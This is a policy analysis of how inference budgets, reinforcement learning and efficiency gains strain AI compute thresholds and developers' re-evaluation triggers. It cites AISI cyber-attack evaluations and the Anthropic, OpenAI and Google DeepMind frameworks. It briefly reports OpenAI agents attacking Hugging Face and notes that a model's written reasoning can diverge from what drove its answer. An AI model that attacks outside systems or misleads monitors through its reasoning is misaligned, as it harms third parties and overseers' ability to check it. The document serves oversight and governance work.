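The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how performance changes with a model's token budget, the number of tokens it can use in one attempt. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each hacking exercise. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow.

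AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80 percent success rate on cyber tasks, the leading models' horizon rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. With a small budget, models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

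AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. In a later AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The performance of a newer version of the model leveled off on the network attack, after it had completed most but not all of the steps on average.

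That last result comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broader study by AISI researchers. They also ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking, with compute budgets well above the usual ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
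| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the budget rose so little, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau, since every model levelled off within the usual budget.

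Some of these gains would be hard to achieve in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and credited it if any of them was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An attacker who can test whether a piece of code works gets such feedback automatically, whereas someone asking for medical advice does not.

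In these experiments, newer models generally gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which suggests that the exchange rate changes over time. The experiments do not measure the rate itself, because the researchers had no models that differed only in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla saw no consistent trend in the gain per token, but AISI's comparison is better controlled, because different models attempted the same tasks under similar conditions.

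### Who can afford heavy inference

If a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, a company can run only 1 percent as many tasks on the same chips. Ord expects this to reduce the immediate effect of a powerful new model. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study the systems before they spread. Heavier use of inference would also end the period in which everyone got much the same AI service. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

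Open-weight models would be less attractive to ordinary users, who would have to pay for all that inference themselves, and stolen weights would be worth less for the same reason. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as a person seeking help with a weapon, could use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on one question, so more models would be good enough to help them.

Cost offers little protection in such cases. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on one set of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year, although his other ways of averaging the data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI also points to falling costs in disputing Ord's view that inference will be a lasting burden. Companies are adding capacity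 too. Epoch AI reports on its *AI scaling* page that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

### Why adding inference to the total fails

Adding inference compute to training compute and keeping the same threshold doesn't work, because even a very long attempt at a dangerous task adds almost nothing to the total. The hypothetical model from the earlier EU calculation has 40 billion active parameters, so generating a token takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP, and an attempt of 50 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Its training took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 2.5 million times as much.

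Widespread use, by contrast, can add a lot of compute without making the answers any better. If the model gave a billion answers a day, at 1,000 tokens each, inference would match its whole training compute in about four months. Adding inference compute to training compute would therefore measure a model's popularity, but the regulator wants to know how much the model can do with a large compute budget for a single task.

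The developer also couldn't know the sum in time for a notification before training, because inference compute depends on how many customers the model attracts and what they ask it to do, and it accumulates for as long as anyone runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model may never know how much inference compute it uses. Ord makes the more basic objection that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included deployment would regulate uses, and the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another.

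### A lower threshold for models trained to use more inference

Ord suggests covering models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference. By his rule of thumb, the lower threshold allows for about 720 times more inference. It would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but not gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5.5 × 10^23.

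This change keeps the main advantage of a training threshold, because the developer can measure the compute and knows its post-training plans before the run begins. But "heavy inference" is hard to define, and Ord accepts that the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less clear. Since leading developers now routinely train models to reason, the condition might exclude few of the models that matter, and the rule would then amount to a threshold of 10^24 for nearly everyone.

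If one firm released an ordinary model and another later turned it into a reasoning model, neither might be covered. R1's reasoning training took only about 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining, far below the EU's one-third limit for modifiers. The lower threshold would need its own rule for modifiers, based on what their training is for.

### A combined score for training and inference

A law could instead turn Ord's rule of thumb into a formal score. Because the score uses logarithms, a hundredfold increase in inference compute adds 1.4 to it, no matter how small that compute is relative to training compute. Ord offers the formula as a way to estimate capability but warns against relying on it too heavily, since the benefit of inference compute depends on the task.

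*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a similar proposal. A model would count as over the threshold if its inference compute above a normal amount were equivalent to enough extra training compute to bring it over. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the paper puts the normal amount at about 10^11 FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that one inference takes about the square root of the training compute, which would be 10^12 FLOP. With a weight of 0.7, this tenfold difference changes the result by a factor of five, enough to determine whether many models are covered.

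Only whoever runs the model can measure how much inference it actually uses, and only after each task. The paper acknowledges that enforcement could be hard in maths and programming, where extra inference can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with only 10^22 FLOP could in principle match one above the EU threshold, and hundreds of models exceed even 10^23 FLOP. Regulators could calculate the score before release by assuming the same multiple of inference for every model, but the inference term would then be a constant, and the score would work exactly like a lower training threshold.

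### Tests at high inference budgets

Testing avoids the need for an exchange rate between training and inference compute. A developer, or an outside evaluator such as AISI, can run a finished model at several inference budgets and see what it can do. Ord favours tests that assume large budgets, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to account for inference compute. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could change the outcome of a risk assessment.

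At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,600 per model, which is small compared with the cost of frontier training. Tests that use billions of tokens would cost far more, and AISI is looking for ways to predict their results from cheaper runs.

Choosing the test budget is harder. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget the developer will offer. That is a sensible minimum, but customers can build agents that make many calls, the developer can raise its limit later, and open-weight models have no limit. AISI looks for the point at which a larger budget no longer lets the model complete harder tasks. If performance is still improving when the money runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Irregular suggests also calculating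 the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to show whether an attack would be affordable as well as possible.

A model must exist before it can be tested, so test results can determine which safeguards it needs but cannot trigger a notification before training. Someone also has to decide which models to test, and a developer below the training threshold may have no duty to test its models.

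### Duties on deployment

Caparelli Piochi would also have developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, with signed technical specifications and audit logs as proof. A developer that hosts its own model knows this figure at release and can report any change. But a limit per call is a poor guide to how much compute an agent uses, because an agent can make many calls on one task. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call and still let models use up to 30 million tokens on one software task, nearly 2,000 times as much. A declared budget per task would be more informative, but a hosting company may not be able to tell which calls belong to the same task, especially if a customer spreads them over several accounts.

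He also proposes logging the model's full reasoning in high-risk applications and letting auditors read it on request. These records exist only after the model has been used, so they are more useful for investigating harm than for deciding which models to regulate. They can also mislead auditors, because researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer.

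Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 could use technology already in commercial service. These ratings assess the technology and are weaker evidence of whether a regulator could rely on it. A second assessor checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

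Cloud companies could supply some of the missing information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers their billing records usable now. But these records do not cover a company's own machines, combine a customer's use of several clouds, or show whether the chips were used for one hard problem or a million easy ones. Finding that out would require inspecting individual requests, which raises much greater privacy concerns than monitoring a few large training runs. Counters built into the chips could give more reliable totals, but researchers cited by Ansari expect them to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

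Deployment duties therefore suit models that a company hosts itself. For an open-weight model, Caparelli Piochi would accept disclosure in its published documentation instead. The developer could report how performance rises with the token budget, but after release only the people running the model would know how much inference they were using.

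## Setting re-evaluation triggers in developer safety frameworks

A developer can't run its full set of dangerous-capability tests after every change to a model. These tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or carry out a serious cyberattack, and a thorough round can take weeks. In the meantime the model may get new checkpoints, another round of RL, better tools or a larger token budget. The developer needs a rule for deciding when the model has changed too much to rely on the last results.

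In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all based their re-evaluation triggers on a multiple of "effective compute". All three had dropped the multiple by the end of February 2026. These triggers are company policies, separate from the legal rules on when a modified model counts as a new one. A company can have good reason to test a model again from the beginning even if EU law still treats it as the same model.

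### Effective compute and how to estimate it

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a developer's methods now get as much out of one operation as they got out of three on the reference date, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A re-evaluation trigger depends only on the ratio of the new model's effective compute to that of the last tested model, so the choice of reference date makes no difference.

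The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described effective compute as roughly what it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Nobody can measure that directly. A developer has to infer it from how well the model performs, and the usual way is through a scaling law:

1. The developer trains a series of small models with the old methods and fits a curve relating their loss to their training compute.
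2. It measures the new model's loss on the same text.
3. It reads off the curve how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that loss.

If the part of the loss that training can still remove falls as a power of compute, with exponent b, the calculation is:

ratio of effective compute = (old removable loss / new removable loss)^(1/b)

If b is 0.05, an illustrative value close to what early scaling research found, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the removable loss by only 6.7 percent. A 1 percent error in the measured loss changes the estimated ratio by about 22 percent. That error is tolerable when the ratio is 2 or 8, but not when it is 3.8 and the policy requires tests at 4. The developer also has to extrapolate a curve fitted to small models to the size of its largest run, which adds an error that is harder to quantify.

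A developer can also measure each new method separately by training pairs of small models, one with the method and one without, and calculating how much compute the method saves. Two methods that each halve the compute needed give a fourfold gain together only if their savings are independent. The savings may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used small experiments to try to reconstruct an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from changes that save more compute in larger models. A developer that tests its improvements only on small models could therefore underestimate the effective compute of its largest one.

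Loss on ordinary text also misses improvements from RL, which can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 switched to tests in risk-related areas, such as coding and science. It redefined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model equal to that from K times as much initial training compute. Anthropic called the best way to track this an open research question.

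### Rival estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Outsiders who cannot run these experiments have to use published estimates of how fast methods improve. These range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The figure of about 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected language models' results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate measures pretraining and provides little evidence about RL, which hardly any of those models used on a large scale.

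*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher estimate, of about 6 times a year. It places models that took different tests on a single capability scale, then estimates how much less compute newer models need to reach the same level. Because this estimate uses benchmark scores, it includes post-training improvements that a loss-based estimate misses, but also any tuning developers did specifically to score well on benchmarks.

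The range of 16 to 60 times a year comes from an analysis by Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, of how quickly the least compute needed to match an earlier capability level falls. It describes the progress of developers who are catching up, who can learn from published methods and train on text written by stronger models. A regulator can use this rate to estimate how soon a smaller company could match last year's leading model. A leading developer has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it would badly overstate its progress if it used 60 to compare its new model with its own previous one.

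A developer should base its re-evaluation trigger on its own measurements, since it knows which methods it changed. The public rates are better suited to checking whether a proposed trigger would fire at a sensible time.

### The early multiples

The first frameworks used multiples of 4, 2 and 6, but the time limits that went with them differed.

| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
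|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated post-training |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

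OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the lowest multiple. The company promised to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities. The framework set no maximum time between evaluations, but it also required them after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough condition turned out to be more important, because the reasoning training behind o1 probably added far too little compute for a doubling, but few people would deny that o1 was a breakthrough.

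Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal, rather than a firm commitment, of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The number 6 also appears in Anthropic's first policy, as the size of a safety buffer. Anthropic meant to design its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round of tests and still be a 1.5-fold increase away from that level. With sixfold gaps between tests, the same buffer would leave no margin. Google DeepMind said it would design its early-warning tests to leave an adequate buffer, but gave no number.

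Anthropic had trouble following its own rules. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past the three-month limit, and that it had not designed those in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its existing techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests also omitted basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

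The new policy dropped the fixed buffer and extended the time limit to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A weak test every three months can be less informative than a good one every six, especially if the weak test underestimates what the model can do.

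The 2024 version also split the work into two steps. Anthropic first made a quick preliminary assessment of whether either trigger had fired, and had to carry out a comprehensive assessment only if one had. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, objected that Anthropic promised to do the preliminary check only "routinely", and favored a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that they did not understand the objection. The objection is fair, though, because a six-month limit does not guarantee a test within six months if the policy sets no date for checking whether that time has passed.

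### How long a multiple takes to fire

If run size and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the delay before a trigger fires is:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth in run size × yearly gain in efficiency)

If training runs stay the same size and efficiency triples each year, a re-evaluation trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute fires after 12 × ln 4 / ln 3, or about 15 months. If runs also grow fivefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the trigger fires after about 6 months.

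| Yearly growth | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size flat, efficiency 3 times | 7.6 months | 15.1 months | 19.6 months |
| Run size 5 times, efficiency 3 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Run size flat, efficiency 6 times | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | 12.0 months |
| Run size 5 times, efficiency 6 times | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

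The actual delay can be longer, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose a company keeps its training runs the same size, triples its efficiency each year and releases a model every five months. Compared with the last tested model, effective compute is 1.6 times as high at the first release, 2.5 times at the second and 3.95 times at the third, so the fourfold trigger doesn't fire until the fourth release, after 20 months. If the company also makes its runs smaller, as OpenAI very likely did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the trigger might not fire for years, because a run a third of the size, made a year later with methods three times as efficient, has the same effective compute as the earlier run.

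Anthropic's 2024 policy called for re-evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months. While training runs were growing, the two triggers nearly coincided, because effective compute that grows 15-fold a year increases 3.9-fold in six months. If runs stay the same size, better algorithms raise effective compute only 1.7-fold in six months. The six-month limit is then always reached first, so removing the compute trigger would change nothing.

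A calendar limit has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on how much the model has improved. When progress is slow, this only wastes some of the testers' time, but when progress speeds up, the model can change much more in the same six months before it is re-evaluated.

There is recent evidence of such a change at Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

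In a baseline where effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from compute and threefold from efficiency, a fourfold trigger fires after 7.6 months. If progress on the index is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.9 times as fast means growth of about 65-fold a year. The fourfold trigger then fires after four months, and a six-month calendar limit allows an eightfold increase. The figures depend on the assumed baseline, but they show why a limit that is strict during a stall can be lax a year later.

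According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. With that evidence redacted, outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

### Converting RL gains into effective compute

The 15-month delay assumes that efficiency rises smoothly at a rate measured mainly in pretraining. The delay would be very different if a developer also converted the gains from RL into effective compute.

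By Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute saved by OpenAI's reasoning methods, adding reasoning training to an existing base model for the first time raises the model's effective compute about tenfold, even if actual compute rises by only a few percent. A trigger set at any of the three early multiples would fire immediately. If later RL improvements tripled effective compute each year on top of the ordinary threefold efficiency gain, effective compute would grow 9-fold a year even if training runs stayed the same size, and a fourfold trigger would fire every 7.6 months.

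Anthropic's 2024 definition left most of this out because it measured improvement in the pretrained model. Post-training came under the six-month limit, which Anthropic set in calendar time because it did not yet have a more precise way to measure the effect of post-training.

A developer that wants to include RL has to decide which tasks to count, because the gains can be uneven, as DeepSeek's were with R1. Suppose RL is worth a tenfold increase in effective compute on reasoning tasks and nothing on other tasks, and the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale. The average increase is 10^w, where w is the weight given to reasoning. A fourfold trigger fires only if reasoning has more than 60 percent of the weight. With equal weights, the average is 3.2, and the developer could release its first reasoning model without any new tests. For dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to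 use the largest gain in any relevant area, because a model that is very good at hacking is just as dangerous if it is poor at trivia.

Some gains can't sensibly be converted into effective compute. If a base model would almost never solve a type of problem however much longer its developer pretrained it, the old scaling curve gives an enormous figure or none. Even when the conversion works, the developer has to measure what the model can do, convert the result into effective compute, and compare that number with a limit, when it could compare the test results with a limit directly. The conversion was useful when developers could forecast effective compute before a run and plan their tests around it. RL gains are much harder to forecast, so that advantage has mostly gone.

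The preliminary tests in a direct capability check must use few enough resources to run often and be hard enough that models do not reach the maximum score. The developer must also hold the token budget constant between rounds or deliberately test several budgets.

### What the companies use now

Anthropic replaced the whole scheme in February 2026. The first policy had linked each capability level to a list of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy also committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3 is organised around Risk Reports, which describe the risks from Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for continuing. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been current in early December.

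Version 3.4 contains no compute multiple for testing. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, including the results of capability evaluations for each model the report covers. It also has to publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
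- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models.

The second rule covers a gap in many release-based policies. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, said leading laboratories' internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about. He wants risk assessments to also cover internal models and models at the start of training. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, a company could complete several models between six-monthly reports.

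But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. The objection to "routinely" in 2024 is stronger here, because "significantly" leaves more room for judgement than a fourfold increase did.

Careful evaluators can also disagree about whether a threshold based on judgement has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But using a private version of the report and extensive internal data, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed METR's reading of the early-warning threshold.

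Anthropic's policy now uses effective compute only to illustrate its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each rise 3-fold in a normal year, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

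In a pretraining stall, this threshold might not be crossed even if AI were doing much of the research. If compute stopped growing and AI helped raise the efficiency gain from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, the total annual gain would still be 9-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic said clearly that it would not count such a case, because a steady overall trend is a reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to repeat tests, since a model that advances at the usual speed still becomes more dangerous.

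In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two statements are compatible, but the policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. It isn't clear whether a finding about future models triggers that requirement for a report on current ones.

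Anthropic has since added a different kind of calendar limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait and recommended 60 to 90 days in general, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait doesn't require any particular test, but it gives testers time before the model can contribute to its successor. Two weeks is still short for the thorough evaluations that Anthropic once found hard to finish in three months.

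OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to major agents it uses only internally. It also covers updates and distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly, and changes in how people can use an existing model that make the earlier assessment unreliable. OpenAI uses automated evaluations for frequent testing, and experts study models more closely where needed. The new criteria for coverage handle RL and distillation better than a compute multiple, but someone has to notice an unexpected improvement before the framework applies to it. The framework also covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, which thezvi complains about in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A new kind of risk may therefore not prompt any tests.

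In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a finished replacement, but two of its posts show the direction. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

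Stage reviews do not depend on run size, so they work equally well whether progress comes from pretraining or RL. However, a model can improve a great deal within one stage. Requiring documentation before each RL run would cover much of that gap, provided the company defines a frontier run clearly enough that it cannot avoid the requirement by splitting one long run into several small ones.

Google DeepMind removed its sixfold compute trigger in February 2025 and promised instead to test its most powerful models regularly and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, but gives no number for either.

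### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

All three companies have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so trigger points are now part of how they show compliance with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, requires each developer to choose its own trigger points, describe them in its safety framework and justify them. The chapter does not prescribe a multiple.

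At each trigger point, the developer runs a lighter evaluation, such as a set of automated tests. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's tools and permissions. The developer must do a full risk assessment before placing the model on the EU market, and must go beyond the lighter evaluations if their results or other evidence suggest that the risks have changed.

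The Code also requires a developer to update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, when it has reasonable grounds to think that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in capability from further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

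The Code sets a standard for inference budgets but no number of tokens. Evaluators need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and under conditions that match the model's expected use. A test that stops at 2 million tokens while the model's scores are still rising would be hard to defend if customers can use 50 million on one task.

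OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the AI Act and depends on the legal compute thresholds, while the separate Preparedness Framework does not use them. This division is sensible because a fixed number of FLOP determines which models the law covers, and the company can use more sensitive measures to decide when to test them.

A developer drafting its own trigger points could combine several simple ones. For example, it might run its light tests:

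- before a model enters internal use and again before public release;
- before and after every RL run that adds more than 5 percent to the model's training compute;
- whenever the token budget available for one task rises tenfold, or the model gets a significant new tool;
- every three months in any case.

It would then repeat the full tests if the score in any dangerous area rose by more than a preset amount, or if six months had passed since the last full round.

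Suppose the developer fully tested a model in January. In April it finishes an RL run that adds 8 percent to the training compute, and the model's success rate on hacking exercises rises from 20 to 35 percent. In June it raises the token budget per task from 2 million to 50 million. Under a fourfold rule based on pretraining, neither change would require a test. Under the combined rule, the April run requires light tests, and the 15-point rise requires a full round of tests if the limit is 10 points. The June change requires light tests at the new budget, even though the weights haven't changed since April.

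These numbers are only illustrative. A 5 percent limit on RL compute would have caught R1 only narrowly, if at all, which is a reason to keep the release and calendar triggers as well. The developer could set better limits by finding the smallest change in its past models that preceded a significant rise in full test results. It should repeat this whenever its training methods change, because a limit based on one generation of RL may be far too loose for the next.

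## Judging whether a plateau makes a threshold more stable or less relevant

A company can drop a trigger that no longer suits its models, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. A legal threshold is harder to change, so lawmakers need to know how a plateau would affect it. If the largest training runs stop growing, a fixed compute threshold would stop falling further behind them and might work better. But models can still improve in other ways, so the threshold could miss more of the models that matter. Which effect is larger depends on what has stopped growing.

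### The argument for stability

Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly while training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 in 2023 used about twice the compute of the threshold the EU later set, and that Grok 4 in 2025 used fifty times that threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warn that a government that underestimates this growth may have too little capacity to enforce its rules or burden too many companies.

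If the largest run stays at Grok 4's size, the thresholds stop falling further behind it. California's 10^26 FLOP threshold would remain at a fifth of the largest run, whereas another year of fivefold growth would leave it at a twenty-fifth. The regulator would deal with mostly the same companies each year and could learn how each one works. A company that trains its models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could expect to stay outside the EU's heavier duties for years. A company above that threshold could hire permanent testing staff, knowing it would keep needing them. Lawmakers would also have less reason to revise the thresholds.

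A plateau only preserves whatever gap already exists between a threshold and the largest training runs. It would suit California's threshold better than the EU's, which was already far below the largest runs by mid-2025.

### The argument for irrelevance

The opposing argument starts from algorithmic efficiency. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. A model trained with C FLOP after t years then matches one that needed C × 3^t FLOP at the start. After two years, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP matches one that needed about 9 × 10^25 at the start. About a month later, a new model trained with the same compute matches one that needed 10^26, California's threshold.

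During those two years, nobody has trained a larger model and no additional company has notified the European Commission. The number of models above the threshold looks normal, so the regulator can't tell from that number that models below the threshold have caught up with ones it used to cover.

The result is sensitive to the yearly gain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table shows how much compute a model at the start would have needed to match a later model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

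| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

Researchers measured these rates while training runs were growing. Some methods save more compute in larger models, so efficiency might improve more slowly once developers stop scaling up. The threshold would then erode more slowly too, though nobody has measured by how much.

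Some models have improved much faster than the table suggests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI publishes it next to its compute estimates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
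| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months using about 1/86 of the compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, but K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 with about 1/11 of its compute. If efficiency had tripled each year, the compute needed would have fallen by less than half in seven months. Moonshot, which developed K2.5, had the advantage of following other developers.

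These comparisons are rough. Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the three scores overlap. Epoch's totals also leave out compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private. Moonshot would have needed to use another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP generating such data to bring K2.5 up to the threshold, which is possible but a lot for a model of that size.

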